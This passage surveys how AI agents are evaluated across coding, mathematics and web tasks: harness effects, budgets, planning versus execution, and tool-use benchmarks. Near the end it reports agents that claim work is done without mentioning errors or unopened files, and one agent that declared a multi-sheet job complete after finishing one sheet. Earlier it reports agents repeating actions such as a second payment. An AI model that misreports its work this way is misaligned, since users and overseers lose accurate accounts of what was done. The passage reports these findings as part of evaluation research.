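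Averaged over models, the harnesses scored similarly, from 42.2% to 44.7%, but a single model's score often depended on the harness. The median gap between a model's best and worst harness was 8.3 points. Among the five best models it was 9.6 points, while the gap between the best and worst of those five in the same harness was typically 7.9 points. The last comparison slightly understates how much models differ, because picking the top five guarantees that their scores are close.

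Here are two of those five in two of the harnesses, Pi (an open-source one) and Claude Code:

| | Pi | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.3% | 55.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra's lead | +4.3 points | −7.6 points |

Each percentage comes from 900 attempts at the same 100 tasks. If Claude Code simply made every model worse by the same amount, GPT-6 Astra's lead would be the same in both columns. Instead it moves by 11.9 points. Statisticians call this an interaction, and for one model m in one harness h they measure it as

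interaction = score(m, h) − mean(m) − mean(h) + overall mean

In the table, GPT-6 Astra averages 60.35, Pi averages 63.15 and all four scores average 61.18. If the effects of model and harness were additive, GPT-6 Astra would score about 62.3% in Pi. It scores 65.3%, about 3 points higher. Which model is better in this table depends on the harness. Over all five harnesses, GPT-6 Astra leads by 62.5% to 61.9%, a gap too small to show which model is better.

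The evidence is mixed on whether each company's models do best in its own harness. All five OpenAI models in ShellBench did worst in Claude Code, but only one did best in Codex, OpenAI's harness. Some gaps between harnesses look more like breakdowns than poor judgment. Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored 56.0% in Pi but only 38.1% in Claude Code, where 18.9% of its attempts met none of the task's criteria, probably because many delivered nothing. That almost never happened in Pi.

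One weakness of ShellBench is that GPT-6.1 Sol, which came third, also graded 90 of the 100 tasks. Its verdicts matched those of human reviewers on 89.9% of the individual criteria they checked, but nobody checked its verdicts on whole tasks.

Smaller tests can't settle such questions. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that changing only the harness setting on τ-bench moved GPT-4o's success rate by up to 27 points. The test had only 15 tasks, so that is a difference of four tasks, and about two of those could be noise from running each task only once.

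### Budgets of tokens, time and money

Most current models have an effort setting that controls how much they reason before acting. In Kapoor and colleagues' tests, higher effort did not improve performance in 21 of 36 comparisons. Those tests used 2025 models, though, and for the Claude models "high" meant only 4,096 tokens of reasoning. In ShellBench, 18 of 19 models did better at their highest setting than at their lowest.

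Gemini 4 Carbon was the exception, falling from 60.4% to 56.3% with more thinking. Nearly all of the decline came from particular harnesses. Its score dropped from 61.3% to 46.0% in Pi but rose from 61.0% to 64.0% in Codex, so whether more thinking helps can depend on the harness.

The effort setting can also change which model scores higher. At the lowest setting, GPT-6 Astra beat the newer GPT-6.2 Astra by 60.1% to 50.5%, but at the highest it lost by 64.3% to 66.4%. Using the same setting for every model doesn't make the comparison fair, because companies define "low" and "high" differently and OpenAI doesn't publish how many tokens its settings correspond to.

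Evaluators can instead fix a budget of tokens, time or money, and each has its own trouble.

A token budget limits how much text the model reads and writes, but harnesses count tokens differently. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three coding harnesses on 50 terminal tasks. Success rates differed by at most 8 points between harnesses, but OpenCode appeared to use about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. Some of this gap must come from how the harnesses count tokens. Goose's reported total for the Qwen model works out to about 750 tokens per turn, which is implausibly low if Goose resends the conversation to the model each turn. Yao, Tan and colleagues measured the same two harnesses on other tasks and found averages of 331,000 tokens per attempt for OpenCode and 249,000 for Goose. A strict token budget based on the harnesses'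 own counts could therefore have cut OpenCode off far too early.

A time limit is easier to enforce, but it favors agents that run on fast servers. *Position* (2026), a paper on coding benchmarks, cites more than 200,000 SWE-bench runs by the company AI21 in which the success rate changed with the computing resources given to each container, even with the same model and harness. Step limits are hard to compare across harnesses, because a "step" may be one click in a browser and a whole script in a terminal. Forty steps may be plenty for the even-square lemma but too few for an airline booking with several forms.

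Customers care about cost. In ShellBench, GPT-6 Astra cost an estimated $0.60 per attempt in Pi and $1.94 in OpenClaw, where it scored slightly lower. Yao, Tan and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol cost almost three times as much in Nanobot as in OpenClaw and completed fewer tasks in full (24.8% against 31.0%). But prices also change for reasons unrelated to ability. The price of o3 fell by 80% after its release, which would improve its place in any ranking by cost.

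A test with a tight budget measures how efficiently an agent works, while one with a generous budget comes closer to measuring what the agent can do at all. If coding agents get eight hours and web agents get 15 minutes, a gap between their scores partly reflects the difference in time limits. Giving both the same limit doesn't fully solve this, since one kind of task may need longer. Testing each domain at several budgets to see where scores stop rising is more informative.

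### One harness for every domain, or the best for each

A common harness gives a model the same prompt, tools and control loop on every task, which removes one obvious difference between a coding test and a web test. But it may suit some tasks much better than others. A harness built around a command line may work very well for the calendar bug but fail on a website that relies on pictures, making the model look worse at web work than it is. Kapoor and colleagues' generalist harness shows how much an unsuitable harness can lower performance within coding alone.

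Testing a model with the best harness for each domain gives a score closer to what the model can do there and to what a customer would get. But the score then also reflects the work of the harness's engineers. If engineers have put more effort into coding harnesses than into browser ones, models will look better at coding. Model rankings also become harder to interpret. On Terminal-Bench 3.0's leaderboard, GPT-5.6 Sol is 0.6 points ahead of Claude Fable 5, but GPT-5.6 Sol ran in Codex and Claude Fable 5 ran in Claude Code, so the comparison is between two products.

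The best harness for a model also has to be the best on tasks that weren't used to choose it. If an evaluator tries seven harnesses and reports the highest score, some of that score is luck. Yao, Tan and colleagues avoided this by choosing a harness for each model on one part of their tasks and testing the choice on the rest. Choosing a harness for each model raised the share of tasks completed in full by only 2.5 to 2.7 percentage points over a single shared harness, and barely changed the average score. A well-chosen common harness may therefore lower scores less than the worst pairings of model and harness suggest, at least on tasks of that kind. Their test doesn't show whether one harness would work equally well for coding and web tasks.

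Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, worked out how far a ranking can be trusted under each reading. They used a later, larger set of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's data, with 29,923 runs. For a ranking of models, their reliability measure on one benchmark is

reliability = M / (M + MT/t + MH/h + E/(t × h))

M is the variance between models that persists across tasks and harnesses. MT is the variance from some models suiting particular tasks, MH is the variance from some models suiting particular harnesses, and E is the remaining variance. The benchmark has t tasks and h harnesses. A value of 1 means the ranking reflects only persistent differences between models.

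Adding tasks shrinks MT/t and the last term but doesn't change MH/h. On Online Mind2Web, reliability for models was 0.148, and infinitely many similar tasks would raise it only to 0.153. Across the nine benchmarks, reliability ranged from 0.15 to 0.84 for models but from 0.94 to 0.99 for fixed pairs of model and harness. A leaderboard can therefore rank these pairs very reliably while ranking the models themselves poorly. The exact figures are uncertain because each benchmark had only two or three harnesses.

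Hardy and colleagues estimate that spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks would raise the reliability of an overall model ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75. But comparing coding with web work requires reliable results in each domain, and the way to get those is to test with more harnesses.

An evaluator can use both a common harness and specialized ones. To select hard tasks, Terminal-Bench's *Harbor-Index* ran three models both in their makers' own harnesses and in a common one called Terminus-2, with three attempts each. A transfer study could similarly test each domain with one common harness and one specialized harness. If a model leads at coding but not at web work with both types of harness, the harness is a less likely explanation. If the pattern appears with only one type, it probably reflects the harness.

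## Measuring reasoning and planning apart from final success

Suppose the booking agent has a suitable harness and a fair grader but still fails. It may have reasoned badly, for instance by miscalculating the price difference and rejecting a flight that cost only $40 more. It may have planned badly and cancelled Friday's flight before checking that Saturday had seats. Or it may have picked the right flight but clicked the one below it, an execution error. All three attempts score zero, but they have different implications for transfer. An agent that gets simple sums wrong may also get a proof wrong, whereas a tendency to misclick won't affect its work in Lean.

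A success can be as hard to interpret as a failure. *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026) points out that models have usually seen a code-hosting site or an online checkout during training. An agent that succeeds there may be remembering the interface rather than working out how to use it.

### What counts as reasoning and what counts as planning

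Reasoning, as before, is working out what follows from the information at hand. Planning covers revising a sequence of actions when something unexpected happens as well as choosing it, and execution is carrying the actions out. In the three jobs they look like this:

| | Even-square lemma | Calendar bug | Flight change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | If n is odd, then n² is odd | The program rejects 29 February because its leap-year rule is wrong | $40 extra is within the $50 limit |
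| Planning | Prove the claim about odd numbers, then derive the lemma from it | Reproduce the bug, edit the code, run the tests | Check Saturday's seats before giving up Friday's |
| Execution | Write each step in valid Lean | Change the right lines | Click on the chosen flight |

Some systems write out their plans, which makes them easier to examine. *LEAP* (2026), a system for formal mathematics, first drafts an informal blueprint that reduces the goal to smaller claims, then turns it into a Lean sketch that records how those claims depend on each other. *MathAdv* (2026) reports that many failed Lean proofs begin with a reasonable idea but break down later because the model leaves out a necessary step, uses an unsuitable command or cites a library result that doesn't exist.

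Researchers disagree about whether a missing step counts as bad reasoning or bad execution. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) defines a reasoning task as one that needs both planning and execution. It treats an arithmetic slip halfway through a long sum as an execution failure, whereas other researchers have taken such failures as evidence that models can't reason.

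### The same problem as text and as a web page

One way to isolate reasoning is to keep the problem the same and change only how the model receives it. Amazon's researchers did this in *Portable Reasoning* by building web pages, which they call "reasoning gyms", around standard question sets, including MATH (competition mathematics), GSM8K (school word problems) and MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects). The model has to read the question on the page, click into an answer box, type its answer and submit it.

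They compared several versions:

- the question as plain text;
- plain text with a few worked examples, where this made sense;
- the question on a web page;
- the web page, with the question's text also in the prompt, to check whether the model was simply misreading the page.

On MATH, the model did substantially better with plain text than on the web page. On GSM8K, its accuracy was high with text and collapsed on the page. Its outputs often mentioned the answer box and a plan to type something in, but skipped the algebra. Amazon suggests that fine-tuning for efficient agent behavior had encouraged short, procedural outputs and suppressed reasoning that the model could still do in text. That is plausible, but Amazon didn't publish scores, name the model or report separate results for prompts that also contained the question, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from misreading the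 page.

Amazon then trained the model with reinforcement learning on the web version of MATH's training questions, rewarding it only for submitting the correct answer. After about one pass through a few thousand questions, the gap between text and web scores was much smaller. Since the model could already solve many such problems as text, the training probably helped it use an ability it already had more than it taught it new mathematics.

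The model also improved on the web version of MMLU, although the training had covered only mathematics. Amazon interprets this as a sign that the model had become better at reasoning while interacting. But the MMLU pages, like those used in training, require the model to read a question and submit an answer, so it may only have become better at using pages of that type. Training another copy on pages with trivial questions would help separate these explanations, but Amazon doesn't report such a test.

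Amazon later made reasoning a separate phase of training, before reinforcement learning on full web tasks. It added harder competition problems, programming exercises, and questions about charts and tables, all with answers that a computer can check. The model began to write longer chains of reasoning and to backtrack more often when a deduction failed. One web task was to count the reviews that contained a certain word. An agent trained directly on web tasks scrolled aimlessly and ended with an error, while one that had gone through the reasoning phase found the right part of the page and refined its search. Amazon also says that the reasoning phase consistently beat supervised fine-tuning alone on real web tasks. That comparison doesn't show whether the reasoning problems mattered, because the model used for comparison had no reinforcement learning.

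In a related test, *GSM-Agent* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) splits each GSM8K problem into a question and the facts needed to answer it, and stores each fact as a document in a searchable database. The agent sees only the question and has to search for the facts. The problems are easy when the facts are in the prompt, since the researchers kept only those that Claude 3.5 Sonnet could solve when given the right documents. With the facts hidden, GPT-5 solved about 67%, a drop of roughly 33 percentage points, and DeepSeek-V3 solved 19%, a drop of about 80 points.

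Most of this loss probably has little to do with arithmetic. GPT-5 found all the relevant documents in only 52% of the tasks. DeepSeek-V3 found them all in 8%, and averaged fewer than one search per task. Models that returned more often to earlier search topics tended to score higher, and a tool that encouraged this helped more than making them search for longer. These agents were weak at deciding what to look for and when to stop, which is closer to planning than to arithmetic. Amazon's model, by contrast, was given the whole question and still failed to solve it. "Interactive" therefore covers at least two difficulties, and a model could overcome one without the other. The exact scores in *GSM-Agent* are uncertain because they come from a sample of 100 problems, 12% of which no model solved.

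### Giving the agent the plan or the missing facts

If an agent fails even when given a good plan, bad planning can't be the whole explanation. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) gave agents human-written plans of about three subgoals each for 104 tasks on live websites. GPT-5 nano completed every subgoal in only 38.5% of the plans and succeeded at 36.4% of the tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded at 29.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 17.3%.

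About a third of GPT-5 nano's actions changed nothing on the page, and 32% of its attempts to go straight to a web address failed. Its actions were invalid 34% of the time when it had to write out each action and its target, but only 2% of the time when it chose from a list of the actions available on the page. Some of what looks like poor execution therefore comes from the harness.

These are small models, and GPT-5 nano also judged the results. The test doesn't completely isolate execution, because the plans left some planning to the agent. For example, one step was to add the highest-rated activity to a wish list, but the agent still had to work out how to find that activity.

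In coding, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ORACLE-SWE*, gave agents correct information instead of a plan. They extracted five items from each task's real fix and tests:

- a test that reproduces the bug;
- the places to edit;
- the code that runs when the bug occurs;
- the functions that the fix should use;
- the existing tests that must still pass.

When agents were given all five pieces of information, they solved at least 97% of the tasks in each of the four combinations of model and benchmark. The reproduction test helped most. When agents had to find the information themselves, they fully reproduced the bug only 20.5% of the time and identified 48.2% of the lines that needed changing. These agents can usually write the fix if they know what it has to do, but they often fail to work out what it has to do.

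However, the reproduction test was the same hidden test that the grader used, so an agent that had it could check its work against the real grader, as it can in Lean. Li and colleagues therefore replaced the test's code with a description of the requirements in words, and the benefit shrank by only 4%. Most of the benefit seems to come from knowing the requirements. Some of the original failures may reflect the vague bug reports that OpenAI found in its audits rather than bad reasoning.

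The gap between 97% and 36.4% is not good evidence that agents execute well in code and badly on the web, because Li and colleagues used larger models, such as GPT-5, and gave them far more specific help. A fair comparison would give the same model equally detailed help in both domains.

Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, kept the coding model and the harness fixed and changed only the source of the plan. The model worked without a separate plan, wrote its own or received one from a stronger model. In a preliminary test on SWE-bench Verified, writing a plan first raised the success rates of two open models by about 2 points in each of two harnesses; one rose from 46.0% to 48.4% in Claude Code. Plans from other models could make a much larger difference, exceeding the loss from moving to an unfamiliar harness. But a stronger model can diagnose the bug while it writes the plan,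 so the weaker model may benefit from its reasoning as well as its planning.

An agent without a separate planning step may still get a plan from its harness. SWE-agent's system prompt contains a default plan, and *From Plan to Action* (2026) tests the effects of removing it, dropping or reordering its phases, and repeatedly reminding the agent of it. Without a test like this, an evaluator may credit the model with planning that the harness's engineers did.

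### Scoring plans and subgoals

An evaluator can also judge a plan before anyone carries it out. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with 4,209 cases. The model either writes a complete plan at the start or sees what has happened so far and chooses the next few actions. A judging model decides whether the plan would work and labels errors, such as a broken constraint or a step that comes before something it depends on.

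GPT-5 got 74.5% of complete plans right and 77.4% of the cases that asked only for the next few actions. GPT-4o got 19.5% and 57.6%. A weaker model may therefore look competent when it can react to each result but fail badly when it has to think ahead. Every model also did worse at predicting three actions than one. Planning includes recognizing when no plan will work. GPT-5 rejected 80% of tasks with contradictory requirements but only 40% of those that lacked necessary information.

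Better plans seem to help, but less than the plan scores suggest. Sun and colleagues had models revise their plans after a critique and then carry them out in τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share of correct plans rose from 43% to 83.5%, but the average reward rose only from 0.62 to 0.69. Poor execution may have wasted much of the improvement. The critique also used the benchmark's own criteria, so the plan scores may have risen more than the plans' actual quality.

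*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) found almost no link between plan scores and success in ALFWorld, a simulated household, with correlations no stronger than 0.181. This may be partly because most plans scored high, which leaves little variation to explain success or failure.

Agents also often don't follow their plans. DeepSeek-V4-Flash carried out its declared steps in order in 45% of runs on Mind2Web, a set of recorded web tasks, and in 25% on SWE-bench Verified. On Mind2Web, the rate fell from 39% for plans of four or five steps to 10% for plans of eight to ten. These figures are rough, because two people who judged whether agents had followed their plans in 100 ALFWorld runs had low agreement (κ = 0.35), and the automatic check agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other.

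Oota and colleagues also built harnesses that force the agent to follow a particular planning method. With the best of these, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 36.0% to 44.2%. For all three models they tested, the best method for code was to split the task into subgoals and hand each one to a separate worker. For two of the three, the best method on both web benchmarks was to try several complete plans and keep the most promising run. The best planning method for code may therefore not be the best for web tasks, although trying several plans also gives the agent extra attempts.

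*AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) compared an agent that plans everything in advance with a step-by-step agent on WebArena. The advance planner's actions matched its intentions more often (89.89% against 82.45%), but it took 20 steps on average, compared with 15 for the other agent and 8 for people. Sometimes an agent chose the right action but failed to carry it out, for example because it wrote a scroll command in the wrong format.

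Scoring subgoals shows how far an agent got. The flight change might have four: open the booking, find Saturday's flights, choose one within the price limit and confirm the change. An agent that misses only the last has a different problem from one that never finds the booking. But a fixed list of subgoals can penalize a valid shortcut, and a plan can be useful without resembling a person's. When Aghzal and colleagues let GPT-5 nano revise its plans once, the plans matched the human ones less closely, but the agent completed more subgoals and tasks.

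*FaithSieve* (2026) points out that if a written proof derives b from a and then c from b, a Lean proof that a implies c doesn't show that either step was correct. The argument may have reached a true conclusion through a false claim. To give partial credit for the reasoning, an evaluator has to check each step separately and make sure that each Lean statement means the same as the sentence it came from.

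### Longer tasks with equally hard steps

Longer tasks are usually harder in other ways too, so lower scores on them don't show that length is the cause. Sinha and colleagues avoided this problem with a task in which every step is equally simple. They gave the model a dictionary that paired common words with numbers. In each turn, the model received one or more words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. The model didn't need to plan or know anything beyond the prompt, so errors came from execution.

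The simplest prediction for such a task assumes that each step succeeds independently with the same probability p, and that a single error ruins the result. The chance of completing H steps is then p multiplied by itself H times, or p^H. To find the length at which success falls to one half, set this equal to 0.5 and take logarithms:

p^H = 0.5  →  H × ln p = ln 0.5  →  H = ln 0.5 / ln p

| Success rate per step (p) | Length at which half of attempts succeed |
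|---|---|
| 0.9 | about 7 steps |
| 0.99 | about 69 steps |
| 0.999 | about 693 steps |

If an agent completes each step independently with probability p, the task length H at which it succeeds half the time is roughly 0.69 / (1 − p) steps when p is close to 1. An agent that makes a tenth as many errors can therefore handle tasks ten times as long, even though an improvement from 99% to 99.9% would look tiny on a benchmark of single steps. With p = 0.99, the agent can complete about 69 steps if it has to succeed half the time, but only about 10 if it has to succeed 90% of the time.

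The formula also shows that task length alone can create a gap in success rates between domains. Suppose an agent gets 99% of its steps right in both coding and web work. It will complete a 10-step web task about 90% of the time and a 40-step coding task about 67% of the time. This 23-point gap comes entirely from the number of steps, so it is not evidence for or against transfer.

Real models don't keep a constant success rate. Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first step of the dictionary task, but when it had to answer without first reasoning in writing, fewer than half of its attempts were free of errors by turn 15. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of the model's earlier answers. Even with a fully correct record, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, which shows the effect of a long context. The more wrong answers they put into the record, the further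 accuracy fell. Larger models were less affected by the long context but still made more mistakes when the record contained their own errors.

Models trained to reason before answering didn't have this problem. When Sinha and colleagues gave the models all the words at once, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, while Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432. If GPT-5's errors were independent, its success rate per step would be about 99.99%. These are 2025 models, and the task is far simpler than agent work. Sinha and colleagues also read records of failed runs in more realistic environments, and judged that earlier errors had contributed to later ones in roughly 20% of failures in GAIA, 33% in WebShop (a simulated shop) and 48% in ALFWorld. The agents in these runs often repeated an action that had already failed. The cause is hard to establish, since an agent may also repeat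 an action because it hasn't found a better option.

Steps can also depend on each other or differ in difficulty. An agent that misreads "Saturday morning" as "Sunday morning" may carry out every later step perfectly and still book the wrong flight. If one step has a 50% chance of success, the chance of completing the whole task is at most 50%, however easy the other steps are.

The formula can also be too pessimistic, because agents sometimes notice and repair their mistakes. If an agent repairs a share r of its errors at no extra cost, its effective success rate per step is

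p + (1 − p) × r

If an agent gets each step right with probability p = 0.99 and repairs an error with probability r = 0.9, its effective accuracy per step is 0.999, and the task length at which it succeeds half the time rises from 69 steps to 693. Asking a model to check its own work doesn't reliably produce such repairs. When Sinha and colleagues tried this, Gemma 3 models improved in the early turns but filled their context windows sooner, and the Qwen3 models that reason before answering hardly improved at all.

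The environment's feedback also affects how many errors an agent can repair. Lean reports an invalid step immediately, while an airline's website may accept a wrong booking without warning. An agent that makes errors at the same rate in both could therefore complete much longer tasks in Lean.

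## Measuring tool use

An agent can find the right flight, plan the change correctly and still fail because it handles its tools badly. Suppose the airline gives its agent functions such as `search_flights` and `change_booking`, so that it doesn't have to click through pages. Using them well has five parts:

- Choosing a tool means calling `change_booking` instead of cancelling the old flight and buying a new one.
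- Forming a valid call means supplying the booking number and Saturday's date in the format the function expects.
- Reading the result means finding the cheapest morning flight in a list of 60.
- Recovering from an error means checking, after a call times out, whether the change went through before trying again.
- Knowing when no tool is needed means simply answering if the customer asks whether $40 is within the limit, or asking which booking they mean if they have two.

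Most tests cover only some of these.

### Single calls

*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) mainly tests whether a model chooses the right function and writes the call correctly. The model gets a request and a list of functions, and writes a call. The grader parses the call into a tree, with the function's name at the top and its arguments below, and compares it with an accepted answer. According to *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026), this method allows differences in argument order and formatting but requires the correct types. For example, the word "fifty" would fail where the number 50 is expected.

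The benchmark has since expanded beyond single calls. In version 4, according to EvalScope's *BFCL-v4*, the documentation for software that runs the test, web search and memory together make up 40% of the score, and conversations of several turns make up 30%. The remaining 30% is split equally among calls to expert-written functions, calls to user-contributed functions, and recognizing whether any function fits the request. A model that improves from 70% to 90% on both kinds of single call therefore gains only 4 points overall.

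The web search tasks come in two versions, with and without the short extracts that normally accompany search results. *AgenticQwen* (2026) reports that Qwen3-235B scored 57.0% with the extracts and 36.0% without them. Both versions use the same kind of question, so the score probably drops because the model has less information when choosing pages and has to read long ones.

A test of whether a model knows when not to call a tool must also include cases where it should call one, because a model that always declines gets full marks whenever no function fits. Kovalenko and Redchych's *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports this problem in a small Qwen model trained on public tool-use data that contained many stock refusals. The model's accuracy on BFCL's expert-written calls fell from 88.0% to 31.4%, while its results on tasks like those in training looked perfect. Filtering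 out the refusals brought accuracy back to 84.8%. The When2Call benchmark, described in *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026), adds the option of asking the user a question.

A valid call can also be harmful. Kovalenko and Redchych label every tool by whether it computes something, reads data, makes a change that can be corrected, or does something irreversible. Their grader replays the agent's calls and checks them for irreversible actions taken without the user's consent, repeated actions such as a second payment, and changes to data that the agent hadn't read first. They cite a finding that leading agents repeated an action in 56–74% of episodes in which the first attempt was still in progress or the request had arrived twice. *Even the Best AI Agents Fail Four in Ten Everyday Tasks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 15.7% of attempts at ShellBench's everyday tasks failed at least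 one safety check.

### Conversations and long tasks

τ²-Bench tests whether an agent can use tools while dealing with a customer, played by another model. In its airline and shop tasks only the agent has tools. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, added telephone support tasks in which the customer has tools too. A customer without mobile data can turn off airplane mode on a simulated phone, but the agent can't, so it has to explain what to do. The grader then checks whether the data connection works.

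Barres and colleagues also ran these tasks without a customer, giving the agent a summary of the problem and control of every tool. GPT-4.1 scored 18 points higher this way and o4-mini 25. These 2025 models could often work out which tool calls to make but had trouble when someone else had to make some of them. The summary also stated what would count as success, so removing the customer may not explain the whole gain.

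The simulated customer makes mistakes as well. Reviewers found errors in 47 of 100 airline conversations, and in 13 of those the error made the task impossible. At that rate, even a perfect agent would score about 87%. In the telephone tasks, where the state of the phone limits what the customer can do, 6% of conversations contained an error that made the task impossible.

*The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduces Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks built from 32 applications with 604 tools. In one of its 108 tasks, the agent collects homework from a mailbox, runs each student's latest Python file and enters a grade of 10 or 0 in a course system. The agent sees an average of about 70 tools per task, most of which it doesn't need. Each task has its own script that checks the final state of the applications.

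The best model in October 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5, succeeded on 38.6% of single attempts. It solved 51.9% of the tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 20.4% all three times. Some failures had little to do with forming tool calls. One agent, which had to fill in a sheet for each year of the 1940s, declared the job complete after finishing only the sheet for 1940.

Every model made some tool calls that failed when executed, but Li, Zhao and colleagues found no significant correlation between how often a model made such calls and its overall success rate. An error message can show the agent how a tool works. Calls to tools that don't exist seemed to do more harm, and the leading models made few of them. Very long results, such as a whole database table, appeared in roughly 15–35% of runs. Most models succeeded less often in those runs, even though many of the tasks were logically simple.

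Toolathlon's instructions forbid the agent from asking the user for confirmation, so an agent that never asks could do well on it but badly when serving an airline customer. Scores varied between groups of applications. GPT-5 scored 40.4% on technology tasks and 12.1% on online shop tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.1% and 39.4%. But the percentages imply only 11 shop tasks, so GPT-5's low score on them may be partly due to chance.

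### The same skill in three domains

Coding, mathematics and web agents all call tools, but the calls differ in what can go wrong:

| | Software | Mathematics | Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical tools | Shell, file editor, test runner | Python, proof checker, library search | Click, type, scroll |
| What a call needs | A correct command | Correct Python or Lean | The right button or screen position |
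| What comes back | Text, often a long log | A value, or Lean's verdict | A changed page |
| How a mistake shows up | Usually as an error or failed test | As a Lean error, or as a plausible wrong number from Python | Often not at all |

In mathematics, the choice of tool also limits what the agent can establish. A Python program can confirm the even-square lemma for the first million numbers, but the agent needs a proof to show that it holds for every whole number.

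On the web, the agent may see a screenshot or a text outline of the page's buttons, links and fields. The outline gives exact text but loses much of the layout. With a screenshot, the agent can see the layout but has to read every value from the image and find the right place to click.

Clicking is no longer the main difficulty in many web tasks. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Qian (2026) audited 150 runs that five web, office and desktop benchmarks had marked as failures, and found that about 15% of the verdicts were wrong. In the genuine failures, agents planned poorly or checked feedback poorly more often than they made errors in carrying out an action. Agents also check feedback when they run tests in coding or use Lean in mathematics, so they could in principle carry that habit between domains.

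### With and without a tool

An evaluator can measure how much a tool contributes by running the same model on the same tasks with and without it. The difference in performance depends on both the quality of the tool and the model's skill in using it.

In *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents*, Tam, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested a small model, Qwen3-4B, on ten types of puzzle and mathematics problem. The model reasoned in writing in one condition, and in the other it wrote its own Python tools from a few solved examples and then called them.

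| Problems | Written reasoning | Self-written tools |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 49.9% | 53.9% |
| Games | 60.3% | 55.5% |
| Algebra | 56.8% | 38.6% |
| Arithmetic | 62.7% | 53.0% |
| Algorithms | 48.6% | 90.2% |
| Overall | 55.7% | 58.3% |

The slight overall gain from tools seems to depend on the algorithms group, which contains only one type of problem, grouping anagrams. The overall figures match a plain average of the five groups. If the algorithms group were excluded, the average would fall from 57.4% without tools to 50.3% with them.

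The untrained model's loss in algebra must have come from writing bad tools or using them badly, rather than from code being unsuited to algebra, because after the training described below the same model scored 97.9% there with tools it had written. The model also wrote only 174 tokens per problem when using tools, compared with about 3,200 when reasoning, so tools made it far cheaper to run even where they made it less accurate.

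### Office work through a browser and through code

Comparisons of coding and web work usually use different tasks and graders for each. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (December 2026) avoids this by giving models the same office work through a browser and through code.

The 52 tasks involve editing files in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. In the browser version of these tasks, the model sees only screenshots and can't read the page's underlying text or open the file directly. It has 15 browser tools, one tool for running several actions at once and one for finishing. Most tasks allow 120 turns, and all have a two-hour limit. A program checks the saved files item by item and gives partial credit, so a score of 98% means the model earned an average of 98% of the points per task, not that it completed 98% of the tasks perfectly.

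GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 all scored 98%, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 97%. Two tasks that require following a drawn line account for most of the points these models lost. On the other 50 tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 100% and the other three scored at least 99.5%. Artificial Analysis tried to make the tasks harder but found no fair way to separate the top models on browser use.

For the code version, the models got the same files and instructions but could only run code, view images and finish. The top models scored 2 to 3 points higher, at a much lower cost:

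| Cost per attempt | Browser | Code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | $0.17 | $0.087 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $2.90 | $0.94 |

Using code cost about half as much as using the browser for Terra and a third as much for Opus. On a set of longer banking tasks, code cost about 80% less for Terra and 90% less for GPT-6 Luna. Under a tight budget, this cost difference alone could make a model look much less capable in the browser.

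Most of the remaining errors were misread values, which caused between 48% and 100% of the points lost by each of the seven models audited. Five models, including Terra and Opus, lost no points to errors in clicking, typing or saving. Retrying often didn't help. For four of the models, 29–54% of the lost points were on items that the model got wrong in every attempt.

The agents rarely noticed or reported these errors. In 349 of 400 finished attempts that lost points, the agent reported the work as done without mentioning any limitation. Coding agents have a similar problem. In *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 agents to review sets of files. In two-thirds of runs the agent left some files unopened, and in about four-fifths of those runs it didn't tell the user.

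The best models perform almost equally well with a browser and with code on this kind of work. But the tasks are nearly saturated, and an office document is a more orderly environment than an airline's live website.

### One set of tools for everything

If each domain needs its own tools, an agent that can fix a calendar program may be unable to attempt a booking online. In *Coding Agents with Multimodal Browsing are Generalist Problem Solvers*, Soni, Li and colleagues (2025) made an early attempt to find out whether one small set of tools could serve coding, research and browsing. They started with OpenHands, a coding harness with a shell, Python, a file editor and a text-only browser. Their version, OpenHands-Versa, added screenshots with numbered buttons and links, a search service, and a viewer for files such as PDFs and spreadsheets. It also prompted the model to review its plan every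 ten steps.

They used the same setup for JavaScript bugs (SWE-Bench Multimodal), research questions (GAIA) and work in a simulated software company (The Agent Company). With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in both harnesses, the results were:

| | OpenHands | OpenHands-Versa |
|---|---|---|
| JavaScript bugs | 31.72% | 31.33% |
| Research questions | 37.21% | 51.16% |
| Company work | 26.29% | 30.86% |

The additions helped most with research and did almost no harm to coding. The agent also used different tools depending on the task. About 40% of its calls on GAIA went to the search service. On the JavaScript bugs, it mostly used the shell and the file tools, and occasionally opened the browser to check whether a fix looked right.

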